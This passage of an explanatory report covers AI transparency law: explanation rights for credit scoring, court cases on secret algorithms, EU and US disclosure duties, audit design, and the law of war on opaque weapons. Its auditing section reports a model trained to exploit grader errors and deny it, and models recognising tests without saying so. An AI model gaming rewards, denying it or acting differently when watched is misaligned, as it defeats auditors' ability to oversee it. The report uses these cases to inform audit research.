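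The reasons can be brief. The bank could choose "excessive obligations in relation to income" from the regulation's sample form. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way of finding the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose it awards points for three facts, requires a total of 95, and refuses an applicant who has 70:

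| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment relative to income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Time in present job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| Past payments | 40 | 41 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

Her main problem is her short time in the job if the lender compares her with people who just passed, and the repayment if it compares her with all applicants. Shapley values also depend on the comparison group, and here the law lets the lender choose it. The choice does little harm when there are only three facts, because the letter would probably mention both problems. But if there were several hundred, the two methods could produce lists of four reasons with none in common.

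The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, however complex the model is. Lenders that use post-hoc explanation methods must be able to validate them, which the bureau warned may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item on the sample form if the real reason is something else. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops must say more than "purchasing history". The circulars interpret Regulation B, which binds lenders whether or not the circulars remain in force.

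CK would probably have been better off at first with an American notice, because a lender has to send one within weeks, without the applicant having to sue. But the lender doesn't have to explain how much a factor mattered or what would have changed the result, and a European court can now require a company to explain both.

### Three courts and three secret methods

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

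In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. He had seen the report and could check the answers and public records behind it, and the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. The court required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the company keeps secret how it weighs the factors.

Loomis could check the inputs but not what the program had done with them. The warnings may not help much either, since judges who read them learn to be careful but not which scores to doubt. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, whether the adviser had been well tested made almost no difference to civilians.

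Teachers in Houston had more success. Their school district used a program from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results, and wanted to dismiss teachers with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores, and the district acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He wrote that if a public body denies people due process by basing such decisions on a secret algorithm, the remedy is to end the policy and let the company keep its secrets. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as nobody could verify them.

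In the Netherlands, civil society groups, a trade union and two writers sued over SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Without the model, the court could not verify the government's account of how SyRI worked or rule out discrimination against the poor neighbourhoods where the government had used it.

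The three scores carried different weight in the decisions. The Wisconsin judge could justify the sentence without COMPAS, whereas the Houston district had made low scores a ground for dismissal. The outcomes also depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. Loomis had to show that the use of COMPAS was unlawful, but he couldn't get the evidence he needed because the method was secret. The Dutch government had to justify intruding on people's private lives, and by keeping its method secret it deprived itself of evidence. None of these courts ordered anyone to publish a secret method. The teachers and the Dutch claimants got the practices they challenged stopped, which an explanation alone would not have achieved.

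### What people get when they ask

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 that a right to explanation could fail because most people lack the time and expertise to use it. Some people have used it with help. Uber drivers, for example, went to court in the Netherlands with the backing of a British union and an organisation that campaigns for workers' data rights. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had closed drivers' accounts by automated decisions and had not shown that its staff were more than symbolically involved. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber still had not properly explained its decisions about two drivers and owed 584,000 euros in penalties.

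Recent German cases show what an ordinary answer contains. Four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores. They received tables listing the scores sent out over the previous twelve months, rating levels, and estimated probabilities of payment (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The tables also listed the types of data used and the default risk for each. The claimants could see roughly which kinds of data were unfavourable, but they also wanted to know how SCHUFA had turned the data into a score.

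The Federal Court of Justice ruled on their cases on 21 October 2026 and sent them back to the appeal court in Dresden. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reports that people are entitled to the fuller explanation only if the score is linked to an unfavourable decision about a contract. But they no longer have to prove how the bank reached its decision. If a company received the score and refused the contract soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive. The court also found that SCHUFA's 2023 answers would be inadequate if the claimants turn out to have this right. The appeal court must now decide what else SCHUFA would have to provide.

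The presumption solves a serious problem of proof. In September 2025, OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) still required anyone who wanted to stop an agency from scoring them to prove the score's role in their individual case. That case concerned a ban on scoring rather than an explanation, but the difficulty of proof was the same.

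In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) argues that the other half of the October ruling reduces a right of democratic control to a tool for limiting damage afterwards, because people can learn how the score works only once they have lost the loan or the flat. The GDPR gives the court some support, since Article 15 ties information about the logic to automated decisions. People can also still obtain their data and scores before they are refused anything. But someone about to look for a flat would benefit most from knowing beforehand what to change.

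SCHUFA may have made part of this dispute obsolete. In spring 2026 it began introducing a new score with twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. Members of parliament who questioned the government about the new score complained, in a paper the Bundestag (2026) published in May, that people still depend on assessments that are hard to follow.

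A correct explanation does not entitle the person affected to a different decision. If it reveals a wrong fact, such as another person's missed payment, the GDPR gives her the right to have the company correct it. If the facts are right but she objects to how the model weighs them, she has fewer remedies. The regional court in Landshut held in *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025) that a score is a value judgement, so it cannot be "incorrect" and nobody can demand its correction. Where Article 22 applies, she can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the reviewer may reach the same result.

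Compensation is also uncertain. LG Bayreuth accepted that a person can claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes, but the Landshut court refused damages for a feeling of lost control where the complaint was only that a company had passed data to SCHUFA. For many people, an explanation will be most useful as practical advice. The bank's applicant, for example, can borrow less and apply again.

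## Disclosure, record-keeping and independent audit

Even a perfect explanation of CK's credit score would have covered only her case. Other transparency duties apply to the whole system and its maker. They require companies to write documents, keep logs, publish some information and sometimes let an outsider examine the system.

### Documents and logs under the AI Act

The EU AI Act bans a few practices, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. A system is high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. Many AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, are also high-risk. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

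Suppose a software company sells the bank its credit-scoring network. The company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, sets out what the provider must do:

- write technical documentation from which an authority can judge whether the system complies, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years after the system goes on the market
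- give the bank instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it
- build the system so that it records events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- design the system so that the bank's staff can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output

The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Authorities, but not the applicant, can demand the documentation and the logs. Article 86 does entitle her to an explanation.

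Logs are the main source of traceability, but the Act lists their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who checked the match. For other systems, the Act requires logs of events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. The provider of a credit model could argue that a log of faults and version changes is enough. An investigator could not then rerun a disputed decision, because the log would not contain the applicant's data.

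Six months is also short, given that OQ's dispute with the credit agency SCHUFA lasted more than seven years. But the period must suit the system's purpose, and banks must keep their logs under the record-keeping rules of financial law, so many lenders will probably keep them for longer.

For most uses in Annex III, including credit and recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. It signs a declaration that the system complies and registers the system in an EU database. Biometric systems may need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a state has authorised to certify products, but providers that fully apply the official technical standards can assess these systems themselves. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other uses if self-assessment turns out to protect people poorly.

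A provider that decides its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it in the database, so outsiders can see who has claimed the exemption. For police and migration systems, however, only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries.

### General-purpose models

The provider of a general-purpose model owes most of its information to the regulator and to companies that build products on the model. It must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell the companies what the model can and cannot do, and give the public a summary of the content used for training.

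Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The provider must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from attackers and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act lets the provider do the evaluation itself, but a voluntary code of practice, which many large providers have signed, calls for independent evaluators in some cases.

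Fines for breaking most of these rules can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days beforehand. Technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and the legislators feared that applying the duties without them would be needlessly expensive. The dates below come from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

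| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and a duty to promote knowledge of AI among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or with certain AI-generated content; enforcement of the rules already in force, including those for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were already on the market before August; bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
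| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige the provider of a credit-scoring system to keep any logs. A system on the market by then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells its network to one bank in November 2027 could sell the same network to a hundred others in 2029 without writing the documentation. The regulation does not specify whether retraining the network on new data counts as a significant change of design. If it does not, the banks could retrain an exempt network every year and keep using it for many years.

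### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, roughly those in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while public bodies get powers to check what they say.

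SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act covers the same kind of large developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
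|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework largely on California's model |
| What they report to the state | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
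| Who receives the reports | Mainly the Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars for a first violation, 3 million for later ones |

A Californian developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The developer chooses the content but must then follow it, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it does not. This gives the developer a reason to be vague, because a promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a named test before every release. Ziosi lists the frameworks' level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

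The company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. Its report on a new model must state how far outsiders took part in assessing the risks, but the company does not have to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits every year from 2030, but legislators dropped that clause before the final vote.

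A developer with annual revenue of 10 billion dollars risks a penalty of only 1 million dollars, or 0.01% of its revenue, for violating SB 53. Breaching the EU's rules could cost it up to 300 million dollars.

### How an audit runs

An audit makes somebody other than the maker check such claims. For example, suppose an auditor examines whether the bank's network treats young applicants fairly:

1. **Criteria.** A law, or the bank and the auditor together, fix what counts as passing, such as an approval rate for applicants under 25 that is at least 80% of the rate for older ones.
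2. **Access.** The bank hands over past applications and scores, or lets the auditor run new files through the network.
3. **Tests.** The auditor compares approval rates, then changes only the age in a sample of files and records how the scores move.
4. **Report.** The auditor writes down the results and what the tests could not cover, and sends them to the bank, a regulator or the public.
5. **Consequence.** The bank corrects the network or stops using it, or a regulator makes it do so.

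New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows how an audit duty can fail at several of these steps. An employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

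The criterion is the impact ratio, calculated by sex and by race or ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. For tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median is used instead of the selection rate. Federal guidelines on employment tests treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

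The ratio can also hide a problem. The city's rules let employers that use the same tool share one audit based on their combined data. Suppose two of them do:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women | Impact ratio for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Employer B | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Both together | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

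The joint audit produces a ratio of 1.0, which indicates perfect equality, although employer A's tool selects men two and a half times as often as women. The ratio also does not prove that the tool is good at finding suitable people, because a lottery would score about the same.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and it does not have to tell anyone if it decides against an audit. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, that its tool is exempt, or that it is ignoring the law.

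The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three quarters of their test calls did not reach the right department.

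Better staff training could fix the hotline, but complaints would still be a poor way to enforce this law, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked women in general. A duty to register exempt tools, like the one in the AI Act, would help more, because inspectors could see whether an employer had claimed an exemption or done nothing.

### What an auditor can learn from outputs

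Auditors who see only a system's inputs and outputs, and not its code, can still find serious faults. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' gender-recognition programs on photographs of members of parliament. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the programs the following year, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors.

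This worked because the question was narrow and the fault was common. Rare faults are much harder to find from outside. If an auditor tries *n* random cases and sees no failure, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a bound found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be almost 0.1%, and a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could fail nearly a thousand times a day. The bound applies only if her test cases resemble real use, so it doesn't cover a fault that appears only when an attacker types a particular phrase.

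Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than this. They distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Measure error rates, compare groups, try to provoke failures |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity | Calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, study its internal workings |
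| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Find the source of a fault, and check whether the company tested what it says it tested |

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, supports this argument. Researchers secretly trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to deny doing so. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributes. Some of the successful teams also used the training data heavily, so the weights alone might not have been enough.

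An auditor who sees only a model's outputs may also mistake good behaviour in a test for good behaviour in general, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its outputs, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can at least look there for signs that it recognised the test.

Some failures arise from a company's conduct rather than from any property of its model. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that, according to internal emails, OpenAI's executives had called for faster model testing, which then took place without proper security checks. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that staff had raised security concerns months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack. To learn about these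 warnings, an auditor with the complete weights would still have needed the emails or permission to interview the staff.

Companies object that giving auditors inside access could leak model weights worth billions of dollars. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work on the company's premises, or send the company tests to run, without taking a copy of the model. Audits of smaller systems need less inside access. For a hiring tool, records of who applied and who was selected provide most of the evidence a bias audit needs, and the weights would add little.

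### Who pays the auditor

Six companies that build or supply many of the most capable American models have promised to hire outside auditors. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the companies signed voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments and that President Trump called them "morally binding".

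The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026, gives the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

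So each company will choose its own auditor, a month before its own standards are due. The auditor has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there and published it in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it did not, and the factories cut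 their pollution. Because the experiment combined several changes, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

Under European law, a provider that needs a notified body's approval can normally choose the body. But the Commission now picks the body, and the provider pays, for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office may also appoint independent auditors when it monitors these systems, and it can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. The White House could borrow this idea by having the six companies pay into a fund that a public body uses to hire the auditors.

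An independent audit is of limited use without an agreed standard. Two accountants who audit the same company should arrive at roughly the same profit, because accounting rules define profit. No comparable rule defines how often a model may help with a cyberattack and still count as safe. Auditors already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but it covers how a company manages its AI and sets no limit on how often a model may fail. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a brief examination with limited access to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would at least prevent a company from presenting a week of testing its chatbot as a full audit.

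### Disclosure that nobody reads

Companies have also become less willing to publish information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of university researchers, scores large AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data and the amount of computing used. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, because the researchers had made the indicators more demanding and added companies that disclose little. But the scores of some companies already in the index also fell sharply, such as Meta's, which went from 60 to 31.

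The index measures how much a company discloses, regardless of what the information reveals about its models. A developer that published alarming test results in full would score higher than one that withheld excellent ones.

Disclosing more information does not necessarily inform more people. In a 2014 study, Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read much of it. A job applicant with ten business days' notice of a hiring tool and no other offer is unlikely to study the tool's impact ratios.

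Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider concluded in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure to consumers almost always fails. Their evidence is strong for documents that ordinary people have to read and apply themselves. It is weaker for safety frameworks and audit reports, whose most important readers are regulators, rival companies, journalists and lawyers. Disclosure of this kind can work even if the only reader is someone with the power to sue, such as California's Attorney General, who under SB 53 can compare what a developer published with what it did.

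Such readers still need the information in a form they can use. In New York City, anyone who wants to compare hiring tools has to search hundreds of employers' websites, as Wright's students did. If employers had to file their impact ratios with the city in a common format, a reporter could sort them and start with the lowest.

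## The law of war and weapons whose workings cannot be explained

The EU AI Act's duties to document, log and explain do not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main constraint in war is international humanitarian law (IHL), whose central rules on attacks come from Additional Protocol I of 1977. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, find no explicit ban in IHL on opaque AI. The dispute is about whether a commander can obey rules written for human judgement while relying on an output that nobody can explain.

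### What a commander has to know

Suppose software marks a house as an enemy command post with a score of 0.92 but gives no reason. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern what a commander may do next. These rules are set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Much of this law is also customary, so it binds states that have not joined the protocol, such as the United States.

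The principle of distinction requires her to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, so she needs grounds for believing that the enemy is using the house. The score can be grounds for that belief if the software has reliably found command posts in similar towns. Scott Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, sees the greatest promise for AI in applying this principle, because software can find patterns in vast amounts of data.

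People are harder to classify than buildings. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but according to a US naval handbook that Sullivan quotes, international law does not define direct participation. Soldiers have to make an "honest determination" from the facts available. A man flagged by the software on the roof with a phone may be directing artillery or looking for a signal. An officer who learns that the man called the same number before each of the last three bombardments can judge what that means, but a score alone gives the officer no facts to judge.

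Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. She has to estimate both and judge whether the harm would be excessive. Software can help estimate the harm, and testers can compare its estimates of how many people are in a house with later counts. The military advantage depends on both sides' plans. Destroying a command post may be worth a great deal on the night before an enemy attack and almost nothing once the staff have moved out. Sullivan cites Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible.

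If the software reports only that an attack would be proportionate, the commander cannot know how it valued the lives or the command post. Testing helps little, because testers need cases with a known right answer, and experienced commanders may disagree about what that is. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer parts of targeting law more objective. This is plausible for counting the people in a house, but a program trained on past commanders' decisions about how many deaths a target was worth would only apply their values more consistently.

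The rule on precautions requires "constant care" to spare civilians. The commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. If she knew why the software had picked a target, she would know what to check. For example, if the software reacted to an aerial on the roof, she could send a drone to look for the aerial and cancel the attack if it was gone.

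Without an explanation, the operator can treat the score as a lead and gather her own evidence about the house. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that people can explain decisions supported by an opaque system if they give the system the right role. Gathering her own evidence would satisfy the rules, but an operator who receives 60 proposals an hour doesn't have time to investigate each one from scratch.

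### Reasons or results

Sullivan argues from these rules that IHL presupposes reasons that a human can assess, because whether an attack was lawful often depends on what the commander expected and why. In his view, keeping a human in charge does not help if she cannot access the reasoning behind a system's output. He concludes that the rush to adopt systems that neither designers nor operators understand will lead to catastrophe.

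That prediction goes further than Sullivan's argument supports. A commander who fires a guided missile usually cannot explain its electronics, and nobody thinks this makes the attack unlawful. She relies on the missile's test record and gives reasons for her choice of target. The same is true when software steers the missile towards a target she has chosen. Sullivan's argument is much stronger when software chooses the target, because it then takes over the part of the decision for which she must give reasons.

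William Boothby, a retired air commodore who was deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, examines the alternative in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). Could good test results be enough, even if the method behind them is unknown? He sees the danger that a system reaches right answers for the wrong reasons and later applies the same logic with disastrous results. He leaves the question open, but several of his points support the view that adequate testing may suffice:

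- Trust can be a matter of degree. States could set a threshold for each use, high for most uses of force and absolute for a decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Humans also make mistakes, and probably more of them as war gets faster.
- Commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within the limits set by the legal review.

London's case for judging medical AI by its accuracy carries over best to tasks such as recognising tanks, where testers can count the errors.

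Boothby himself qualifies the comparison with humans. When an officer makes a mistake, others can usually find out why and learn from it, but with an opaque system this may be impossible or take too long. The assumption that an issued weapon is lawful does not extend to the target, so the commander still has to verify, for example, that a particular house is a command post.

Under Boothby's conditions, testers would need a complete list of the factors that can make a system perform wrongly, including hacking, bias, corrupted software and deception by the AI, and would have to test for all of them. They would also have to show that the system reliably warns its operator when it is malfunctioning. Kwik and Van Engers quote the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who hold that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. If they are right, testing alone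 cannot meet Boothby's standard, and states would have to lower the standard or confine the weapon to conditions simple enough to test. Open sea with no civilian shipping is much more likely to qualify than a city.

Boothby also expects states to go ahead with such weapons whatever lawyers conclude. A country fighting for survival will probably not give up a decisive advantage just because nobody can explain how the weapon works.

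### How a legal review runs

Procedures differ, but a legal review under Article 36 of the protocol goes roughly like this:

1. Reviewers describe the weapon and the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use it.
2. They check whether the law bans weapons of this type altogether, as it bans poison.
3. They ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
4. They ask whether its users can aim it at a specific military objective and control its effects.
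5. They approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions on when and how to use it.
6. They look at it again if the weapon or its intended use changes.

Software matters little to the third step. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a machine that fires poison darts, which is unlawful because of the darts and would no longer be unlawful if the same AI fired ordinary bullets.

The fourth step is harder for a weapon that has learned to recognise its targets. Kwik and Van Engers recall the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal judged indiscriminate in 2007 because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Engineers can measure how far such a rocket strays at a given range, and the next rocket of the same type will stray about as far. The error rate of a learned detector, however, can change with lighting, crowds or a coat of paint. An isolated malfunction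 does not make a weapon unlawful, but Kwik and Van Engers hold that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably.

The first step also becomes more important. For a rocket, the intended circumstances include range and terrain. For a learning system, Boothby adds the kind, source and quantity of data it will receive and its exact task. A detector approved for video from one type of drone may need another review before it processes video from a different type.

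Retraining creates the largest problem. If a review takes six months and developers update the detector every four weeks, the armed forces will have received six newer versions by the time reviewers approve the original. Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, questions whether Article 36 reviews suit machine learning and points to the need to review such systems repeatedly. Reviewers would then need a rule for deciding which updates require another review. A new colour scheme on the operator's screen probably wouldn't, but new training data might, even if the rest of the code stayed the same.

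Some software may never undergo legal review. Article 36 covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a ministry might classify a program that only proposes targets as office software. That classification would be harder to defend the more closely operators follow the proposals. Afina also examines this question of scope.

Even a willing reviewer may not know what to look for. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, attributes poor reviews to applying abstract rules to technically complicated systems. The reviewer must decide which technical, operational and institutional factors to consider, and can easily miss some. Developers have the reverse problem. They must turn "excessive" civilian harm into a specification, and many have no legal training.

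### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an army runs 3,000 independent trials of a weapon and it never selects a wrong target. Like the auditor with 3,000 clean tests, the army can be 95% confident that the weapon fails in no more than about 0.1% of uses. At that rate, 10,000 uses would result in about ten failures on average.

| Test record | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
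|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent trials, no failure | 0.10% | 10 |
| 3,000 independent trials, one failure | 0.16% | 16 |
| 30,000 independent trials, no failure | 0.01% | 1 |
| 30 scenes, each run 100 times, no failure | 9.5% | 950 |

The last row also describes 3,000 runs, but they consist of 30 scenes repeated 100 times each. A network that does not change gives the same answer for the same picture, so the repeats add no information and the army has only 30 independent results. A supplier who advertises 3,000 clean trials should have to say how many different scenes they contained.

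Ten failures in 10,000 uses might be better than soldiers would manage. To find out, the army would have to test soldiers on the same cases and consider how serious each failure is, since mistaking a school bus for a tank is worse than mistaking an empty lorry for one.

These bounds hold only if the trials resemble the battlefield, both in setting and in the proportion of fighters to civilians. Suppose a detector flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95% of the people it flags are fighters. In a town where 20 of every 1,000 people are fighters, it flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians per 1,000 people, so only 28% of those flagged are fighters. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but a commander who relies on the test report will wrongly expect 95% of the people flagged in the town to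 be fighters.

An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. If he discovers that strips of tape on a lorry's roof make the detector mistake it for an ambulance, the failure rate for his lorries may rise to nearly 100%, whatever the rate was in trials. Testers can try only the tricks they think of. An explanation is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about performance, because engineers who know that the detector relies on the outline of the roof can test what happens when somebody alters it.

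### Before, during and after use

Kwik and Van Engers ask who needs to understand an opaque model, and when. Their answer changes over the weapon's life.

Testers and reviewers most need to understand how an AI weapon works before it is used. Kwik and Van Engers compare testing to an exam in which students have to show their working, because a right answer alone does not prove that they understood the problem. The period before use is also the best time to redesign the model and to write instructions that account for its weaknesses, such as a ban on using the weapon in towns.

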